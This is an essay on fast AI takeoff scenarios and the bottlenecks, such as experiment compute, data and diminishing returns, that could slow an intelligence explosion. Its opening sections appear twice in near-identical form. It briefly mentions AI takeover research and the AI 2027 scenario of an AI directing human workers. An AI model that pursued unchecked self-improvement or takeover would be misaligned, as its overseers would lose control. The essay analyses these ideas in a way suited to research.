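# The assumption that AI research can accelerate without new bottlenecks, and what could break it

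## How a fast takeoff is supposed to work

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. In most versions of the idea, AI systems become good enough to do the work of AI researchers and develop better systems, which then carry out the next round of research. Writers on the subject call the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Lilian Weng, who co-founded a rival laboratory, left it to lead OpenAI's work on self-improving AI.

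### What goes into an AI system

Developers build a modern AI system from a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure slightly changes those numbers, example after example, until the network predicts text well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the network, which run on specialised chips. Data is the text, images and worked problems that the network learns from. In this debate, "algorithms" (or "software") covers the rest of the recipe: the network's structure, the training procedure, the methods for preparing data, and even the program that lets a finished model use a web browser. Another input is the researchers, who think up changes to the recipe and test them in experiments that need additional chips.

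Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its researchers find a method that reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The company has also bought more chips and can now train with 450 units. Its effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has gone from 100 to 450 × 3 = 1,350. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old method on 1,350 units.

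In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. They also put the growth in effective compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, at 100,000-fold to a million-fold. Over that period, OpenAI's models went from writing grammatical nonsense to answering hard questions about law and science.

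The threefold figure is less certain than the compute figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range, which the research organisation Forethought cites in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), implies a yearly gain of between slightly less than twofold and about fivefold. The measure also misses a lot of progress that nobody has a good way to convert into compute saved, such as the new abilities users gained when OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

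### Once round the loop

Now suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job. The job consists of reading the literature, having an idea, writing code to test it, running the experiment and interpreting the result, all on a computer.

The company's first advantage is that it can copy its automated researcher. Each human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but an AI system needs training only once. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* estimates that training a system takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained one automated researcher can run many copies of it.

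If these copies discover a way to halve the compute needed to run the model, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips almost immediately. If they also discover a way to train more efficiently, the company can train a more capable model with the same compute as the last one. This takes longer because the new model has to be trained. Copies of the new model then work on the next round of improvements. They are more numerous and more skilled than their predecessors, and the company hasn't had to buy more chips or hire anyone.

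Human researchers already produce the kind of gains a fast takeoff requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about four cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) in less than three years. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that drop, but Forethought attributes most savings of this kind to software.

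A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee accelerating progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing the next copier at Xerox, so photocopiers technically helped improve photocopiers. The effect faded immediately because copying paper is a tiny part of designing a copier. Automated AI research differs in that its product, a better researcher, is also its main input. Even so, successive rounds of improvement speed up only if each one yields enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next.

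### From Good's argument to dated scenarios

The argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

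Good's argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how long the design would take, how many prototypes the machine would have to test, or what it would need to build them from. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is a strong claim for an argument without quantities. The recent scenarios are largely attempts to supply those quantities.

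Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a fast takeoff in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year, and developers were making further gains by turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. Extending these trends, he called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the abstract for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a public conversation with him.

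The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes the intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expects the chips available by then to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. He presents this as a rough estimate that depends on assumptions such as a person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute. Although research effort would rise about a million-fold, he assumes progress would speed up only tenfold, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Effective compute would grow 100,000-fold, comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from systems that already match human experts.

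*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scenario month by month, at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It tracks the company's pace with a "progress multiplier", the speed of algorithmic progress relative to what humans would manage without AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it, which the scenario equates to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier is only 4, because coding is one part of research and the other parts limit the overall speed. By June it is 10, so a year of algorithmic progress takes about a month. Overall AI progress speeds up only about fivefold, because half of it comes from growth in compute, which continues at its usual pace. In August an AI system surpasses human researchers at every part of AI research. In September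 the multiplier reaches 50, and by December the company has superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

These dates were never a firm prediction. At publication, 2027 was the single most likely year in the forecasts behind the scenario, but the median estimates were somewhat later. A follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

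Both scenarios account for bottlenecks, though critics sometimes write as if they didn't. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a million-fold increase in research effort speeds up progress only tenfold. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a large number of superhuman coders speeds it up only fourfold. The disagreement is about how much bottlenecks reduce the speedup and whether that reduction stays manageable as the process continues.

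### Three loops, and where robots come in

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI takes over and, by implication, what stays the same.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What stays fixed | Main delay in each round | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
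| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | The stock of chips | Training a new model: about three months | About 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | The number of chip factories | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All labour, including mining, building and running factories | Only natural limits such as energy and raw materials | Building factories: years | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

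The last column is very rough. The software entry, for instance, combines an estimate that AI training might start out about 100,000 times less efficient than human learning with a guess that algorithms could eventually become ten million times more efficient than the brain. I would not rely on either number, but the basic mechanism doesn't depend on them. They mainly affect how long an explosion could last.

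## How a fast takeoff is supposed to work

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. In most versions of the idea, AI systems become good enough to do the work of AI researchers, and their research produces better systems, which carry out the next round of research. Writers call the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Lilian Weng left a rival laboratory she had co-founded to lead OpenAI's work on the same goal.

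### What goes into an AI system

Developers build a modern AI system from a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, over many examples, until the network predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the network, which run on specialised chips. Data is the text, images and worked problems that the network learns from. "Algorithms" (or "software") in this debate means the rest of the recipe, including the network's structure, the training procedure, the methods for preparing data, and even the program that lets a finished model use a web browser. Progress also depends on researchers, who think up changes to the recipe and test them in experiments that need additional chips.

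Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later its researchers have a method that reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The company has also bought chips and can now use 450 units. Its effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has gone from 100 to 450 × 3 = 1,350. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old method on 1,350 units.

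Those growth rates are close to the real ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. They also estimate that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4, about four years later. Over that period, OpenAI's models went from writing grammatical nonsense to answering hard questions about law and science.

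The threefold figure is uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range is equivalent to yearly gains of between a bit less than twofold and fivefold. The research organisation Forethought cites it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The measure also misses a lot. For example, OpenAI gave users something new when it turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, but nobody has a good way to convert that improvement into compute saved.

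### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job. The job consists of reading the literature, having an idea, writing code to test it, running the experiment and interpreting the result, all on a computer.

The company's first advantage is that it can copy its automated researcher. Each human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but an AI system needs to be trained only once. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* estimates that training a system uses 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it. The chips that trained one automated researcher can therefore run many copies at once.

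Suppose these copies discover a way to halve the compute needed to run the model. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips almost immediately. Suppose they also discover a way to train more efficiently. The company can then use the same compute to train a more capable model, though a new training run takes longer than adding copies. More copies of a more skilled model can then work on the next round of improvements, without the company having to buy chips or hire anyone.

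Human researchers already produce the kind of gains a fast takeoff requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about four cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in less than three years. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of the drop, but Forethought attributes such savings mostly to software.

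A feedback loop alone is not enough for a fast takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier, so in a strict sense photocopiers improved photocopiers. The effect faded almost immediately because copying paper is a tiny part of designing a copier. Automated AI research differs in that its product, a better researcher, is also its main input. Even so, each round of improvement comes faster than the last only if the gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

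### From Good's argument to dated scenarios

The argument for a fast takeoff dates to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

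Good's argument only shows that the machine could design a better one. It leaves open how long the design would take, how many prototypes the machine would have to test, and what it would need to build them. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is a strong claim for an argument without quantities. The recent scenarios are largely attempts to supply those quantities.

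*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the best-known attempts to explain how a fast takeoff could happen. He started from the trends that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing roughly threefold a year, and that developers were making further gains by turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. Extending those trends, he called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the abstract for a 2024 public conversation with him, also titled *Situational Awareness*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

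The series' second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes the explosion itself. Aschenbrenner expects the chips available by then to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. He presents this as a rough estimate, which assumes, among other things, that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. Although research effort would rise about a million-fold, he expects progress to speed up only tenfold, chiefly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, increasing effective compute 100,000-fold. The gain would be comparable to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from systems that already match human experts.

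*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It measures the speedup with a "progress multiplier", the speed of algorithmic progress relative to what humans would manage without AI. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system that codes better than any human. *AI 2027* equates these to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier is only 4, because coding is one part of research and the other parts limit progress. By June it is 10, so a year of algorithmic progress takes about a month. Overall AI progress speeds up only about fivefold, because half of it normally comes from growth in compute, which continues at its usual pace. In August an AI system surpasses human researchers at every cognitive part of AI research. In September the multiplier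 reaches about 50, and by December the company has superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

These dates were not a firm prediction. At publication, 2027 was the single most likely year in the team's forecasts, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

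Both scenarios account for bottlenecks. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate only a fourfold speed-up from large numbers of superhuman coders. A sceptic therefore has to argue that bottlenecks would slow research more than these scenarios assume, or that they would become unmanageable as the process goes on.

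### Three loops, and where robots come in

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops according to which work AI takes over.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | What stays fixed | Main delay in each round | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | The stock of chips | Training a new model: about three months | About 10¹²-fold |
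| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | The number of chip factories | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | All labour, including mining, building and running factories | Only natural limits such as energy and raw materials | Building factories: years | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

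The last column is very rough. The software entry combines an estimate with a guess. The estimate is that the first AI to match top humans might need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in learning, and the guess is that algorithms could go on to become ten million times more efficient than the brain. These numbers affect how far an explosion could run before it hit a physical limit, but the mechanism does not depend on either being right.

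If the software loop alone sustains accelerating progress, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Adding the chip technology loop gives what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, and all three loops together give a "full-stack" explosion. Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates the effect of software. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, which could only speed up the process.

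The short delay is the main reason to think the software loop would run fastest. Some improvements do not need a new model, since developers can fine-tune an existing one in far less than three months. Forethought also expects AI companies to automate their own research first, because they have access to their own workflows, can generate the training data in-house, and benefit directly. Chip research is harder for them to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at firms that do not build AI, and testing a new manufacturing technique takes a physical experiment.

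Only the third loop needs robots, because machines would then have to dig up materials and put up buildings. So, on this account, a slow start in robotics does not prevent an explosion. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers can do machine-learning research even if they cannot walk round the office or make coffee.

The loops need not follow one another smoothly. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software would quickly improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, leaving a lull until the chip loops sped up. In a more gradual scenario, the first two loops are too weak to produce any acceleration, and growth becomes explosive only after robots are building chip factories. The fast scenarios require software to improve at least a millionfold, so that the resulting AI can shorten the delays in chip design and construction before the software gains run out.

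### The usual order of events

The first milestone is AI-human parity in research, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define as the point when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. The definition counts the combined contribution of all the AI systems in the world, so it does not require any one system to resemble a scientist or to beat every scientist at everything.

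They think parity matters because AI research effort could then grow much faster than human research effort. They estimate that the efficiency of running AI improves about tenfold a year, and that the stock of chips for running it grows about 2.5-fold. If companies used all of this to run more copies, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. If each side's effort at parity counts as 1, the total is 2. A year later the humans contribute 1.04 and the AI systems 25, so the total has risen thirteenfold. The calculation assumes that every extra copy is worth an extra researcher, and they concede there is room for disagreement about this. They also think it leaves out a factor that could make progress faster, since companies could use the gains to run smarter systems instead of more copies.

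MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to research of every kind. A software explosion only requires AI to match humans at AI research, which the usual account expects to happen before AI matches them in other fields. The explosion then takes place inside data centres, perhaps with little visible change outside them. Aschenbrenner remarks that people may well still be getting haircuts as normal while AI systems improve one another at ten times the old pace.

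AI takes on the rest of the economy's work only afterwards. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a Transformer article that compares the optimists' and sceptics' cases, describes how this is expected to happen. Automated researchers develop a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's, and AI systems use it to learn law, medicine or factory work from mostly synthetic data and a small number of real examples. In *AI 2027* this step takes a few months. The system that emerges from the software explosion has had no special training outside AI research, but it can teach itself other fields from readily available materials until it surpasses the top human experts. The case for a fast takeoff depends heavily on this step, and skill at improving algorithms is not obviously the same as skill at running a hospital or a mine.

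Physical work is automated last. Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly an algorithms problem that superhuman researchers would solve, and he expects testing and early production to add a few years of delay at most. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, humans do the manual work at first. During 2028, large numbers of workers move into special economic zones to build factories, and an AI system directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy, cut off from all trade with humans, would double in size about once a year.

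## What the assumption claims and what counts as a bottleneck

In all of these scenarios, thinking becomes plentiful first, and everything else has to keep up. A fast takeoff therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else the AI systems need will run short badly enough to hold them back. This assumption, which proponents seldom write down in full, consists of six claims.

1. Experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, does not cap progress.
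2. AI systems can learn what they need to without data that only people or the outside world can supply.
3. AI systems can check results as fast as they produce them.
4. Robots let physical research keep pace with research done on computers.
5. Where better software is not enough, companies can build chips, power plants and robots fast enough.
6. Relieving one of these limits does not expose a tighter one behind it.

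All six are matters of degree. Research always has a slowest step, and the dispute is over how slow it will be.

A software intelligence explosion requires only some of these claims to hold. It depends most on the claim about experiment compute, because the stock of chips stays fixed by definition. Greenblatt and Mallen, who write about the risk of an AI takeover, ask the more practical question of whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over without first using AI to raise the production of computing power more than tenfold. If so, robots and new factories matter only after that AI is built.

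The claim about data is narrower too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter across the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI systems stayed mediocre at running a hospital because they lacked data about hospitals. Results are also easier to check in AI research than in most fields, though how easy varies by problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems like making a finished model cheaper to run, where a developer can measure the saving directly, and less with redesigning the network, where testing an idea costs much more.

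The wider transformation needs all six claims to be true, including the broad form of the claim about data. The claims are partly linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities doesn't give the chance that all six are true. For example, AI systems that could learn from very few examples would need less data, and they would probably also get more out of each experiment and design better robots. If the claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 26%.

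### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits the whole process, no matter how abundant the other inputs are. The simplest formula for a bottleneck comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that the parts of a computation that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can run.

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them reading, thinking and coding, and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI systems do the people's work 30 times faster, the 90 days become 3, so the project takes 13 days and goes 7.7 times faster. Even if the AI systems did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so improving the AI's thinking can't speed it up more than tenfold. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, which stays below 1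 / (1 − p) however large s becomes.

The same arithmetic shows how one limit can hide another. Before automation, halving the time that experiments take would have saved only 5 days out of 100, so few people would have bothered. After automation, it cuts the project from 13 days to 8. If the company then makes experiments nearly instant, it may find that the next limit is the half day someone takes to approve each one.

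Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, though, and research teams can change theirs. When thinking takes almost no time, a team can put what used to be a month's work into planning an experiment that it would once have run on a hunch, and it then needs fewer experiments. Amdahl's law has no term for how far thinking can replace experiments.

### A formula with some give in it

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

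Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems. The weight α is how much compute matters relative to labour. The parameter ρ measures how readily one can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input sets a ceiling on output.

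The ceiling is the pace of progress that results when labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed. If today's labour, compute and pace of progress all equal 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, a negative ρ makes the term L^ρ shrink towards zero as labour grows, leaving Y = 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most 32-fold. The table compares such ceilings with the speeds that the same formula gives for large but finite workforces.

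| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the ceiling on research speed, but the ceiling often matters little because research stays far below it. At ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is a 1,024-fold speedup, and a million-fold increase in labour gets research only about a tenth of the way there. Forethought considers values between −0.2 and 0 most likely, and argues that the choice within that range matters little in the early stages, when labour has grown up to a thousandfold. This seems to understate the difference, since a thousandfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speedup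 at ρ = −0.2 and a 32-fold speedup at ρ = 0.

Aschenbrenner's guess that a million-fold increase in research effort would bring a tenfold speedup corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3. At that value, the maximum possible speedup is also about tenfold. On this reading, his automated researchers would already be close to the maximum, and adding more of them would bring almost no further speedup.

Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and machinery elsewhere in the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They measure the effect of having more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to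 zero, perhaps because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need decades to do that, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This is speculation, though it does identify a real gap in the evidence.

It also objects to the shape of the formula. A production function with a ceiling describes a process that needs all of its inputs, so the scarcest input limits output. But the search for better AI may have several alternative routes, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better programs around an existing model. If any one of them needs little compute, researchers will take it, and the pace of progress will depend on the best route available. This is a good reason to doubt a ceiling of 2 or 6, but weaker support for an open-ended explosion, because a route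 that needs little compute can stop producing gains for other reasons.

### Where the calculation starts

The ceilings also depend on giving labour and compute equal weights, which means that one per cent more of either would currently speed up progress by the same amount. Critics of the ceiling argument ask what happens if the formula starts from a different point.

Assuming ρ = −0.5 and equal weights puts too low a limit on how much extra researchers can speed up AI progress. Suppose the world had its present stock of chips but only one person working on AI, who was as able as the median employee of an AI company but thought ten times more slowly. Under those assumptions, adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress at most four times faster. Yet real AI companies, which have no superintelligent staff, progress far more than four times faster than he would alone.

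The formula also fails when the inputs are reversed. A full staff of modern researchers whose only computer was an abacus could use it to conclude that no number of chips would speed them up more than fourfold. Trusting the ceiling therefore requires believing that labour and compute happen to be in balance now. The critics think this would be an astonishing coincidence, because the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly a hundred-million-fold over 13 years, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold.

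A decent reply is that equal weights are wrong for the lone researcher, who can't even write enough code to occupy the chips he has. More chips would barely help him, so labour should carry nearly all the weight. AI companies today, by contrast, pay enormous salaries for good researchers, and those researchers still ask for more compute. The balance between the two inputs needn't be a coincidence, because a company that can buy either will put more money into whichever helps more per dollar. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this when they infer the importance of each research input from its share of spending.

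The historical part of the objection is harder to answer. If labour and compute were strong complements, the much faster growth of compute should have made labour a hard limit long ago. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but that share has not shrunk. This is evidence against strongly negative values of ρ for compute in general. It is weaker evidence if the scarce input is large experiments, because each one has become more expensive as models have grown.

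### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) extends the idea from two inputs to the long chains of tasks that make up an economy, and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. It can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, so its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

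The standard illustration of a bottleneck is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because a rubber seal went brittle in the cold, even though thousands of other parts worked. Jones similarly argues that making 17 of the 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects, because the other three still limit the chain's strength. He estimates that an infinite amount of software would make the United States about 2% richer, since software accounts for about 2% of its output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports that total output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs.

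That last figure depends on very poor substitution. In the formula above, with equal weights, a ceiling of 1.19 requires a ρ of about −4, far below any value in the table. The 2% figure covers only the direct benefit of free software and leaves out whatever researchers might discover with that software, which a fast takeoff depends on.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the production of new ideas as well as goods. Both come from many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so even if every task but one had infinite output, total output could not exceed that of the remaining task. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but existing machines had still improved as they did, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. This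 suggests that better machines raised productivity little unless they took over new tasks. The estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

Growth in the model accelerates slowly. If AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In an extreme version, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

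These points apply much more to the wider transformation than to a software explosion, which could happen in full while national output hardly moved. In Jones's matrix example, the weak link is deciding what to work on, a cognitive task that proponents of a fast takeoff also expect AI to take over. The chain of tasks inside an AI company is short, and if AI can do all the cognitive work, experiments are the main link left.

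### Diminishing returns and the condition for acceleration

Progress can also slow without a bottleneck, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. We can tell this from a bottleneck by imagining an increase in every input at once. More chips will get automated researchers moving again if they are waiting for chips, but if good ideas are running out, adding both researchers and chips will still yield less progress than the previous increase did.

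The usual measure of these diminishing returns is a number called r. Davidson, who also wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the subject) doubles. If r is 2, cumulative research has to grow by about 40% to double algorithmic efficiency. If r is 0.5, it has to quadruple. In the simplest models, software progress speeds up on its own when r is above 1, holds a constant exponential rate when r equals 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

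Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that allows for bottlenecks. They ask by what percentage (E) a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the amount of new efficiency that researchers add each month, with outside inputs such as human labour and chips held fixed.

- If E is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. The feedback loop fizzles out, although efficiency itself goes on rising.
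- If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate.
- If E is above 1, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself.

Two effects add up to E. One is the direct effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of the next ones. The other goes round the loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI and from more capable AI to more research. If all research inputs combine into a single quantity of research effort, the condition for acceleration becomes a product of three factors:

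r × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each "response" is the percentage change in one quantity when the other changes by 1%. Diminishing returns lower the first factor, and a bottleneck in research lowers the second.

Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers, and that their labour is the only input to research. The last two factors then multiply to 1, so r has to exceed 1, the familiar threshold. If experiment compute has half the weight, as in the table, doubling the researchers raises total effort by only about 40%. The two factors then multiply to 0.5, so r has to exceed 2.

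With ρ = −0.2, that threshold rises as labour becomes more abundant, because each extra 1% of labour contributes less. After a thousandfold increase in labour, r would have to exceed 5, and after a millionfold increase, 17. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, prove more generally that with an elasticity of substitution below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, and growth can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion unaided. However, their result concerns the process in the limit, and a loop that eventually weakens may still produce a lot of progress first.

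Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they describe two ways for one to end even without a shortage of chips. A training method may have two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute. If AI reduces one part's compute use by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency has not quite doubled. Or a part may have a natural maximum. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can improve it at most twofold. The last of the six claims is false whenever this happens to enough parts at once.

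### Delay or stop

A bottleneck can lengthen a takeoff without preventing it. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 70% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes 0.7 years, then 0.49, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, though in reality the process would hit some physical limit first. If research needs only AI labour, r = 2 produces a ratio of about 0.7, because each doubling requires about 1.4 times as much research as the last and twice as many researchers are available to do it.

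If every step takes 50% longer, the steps take 1.5 years, 1.05, 0.735 and so on, which adds up to 5 years. This is a delaying bottleneck, because each step is still shorter than the one before. A critic who shows that experiments slow research this much has shown only that the explosion would happen later.

A stopping bottleneck makes each step take longer than the last. If the first step takes a year and each later step takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten steps take about 26 years, and the total grows without limit as more steps are added.

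The effect of a fixed delay falls between these two. If every step requires a new three-month training run, no step can take less than three months, and progress settles into a steady exponential pace. Forethought treats the length of training runs as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, alongside the fixed supply of compute for experiments, and finds plausible workarounds for both. For instance, a company with more efficient algorithms could use them to train a model of the same quality in less time.

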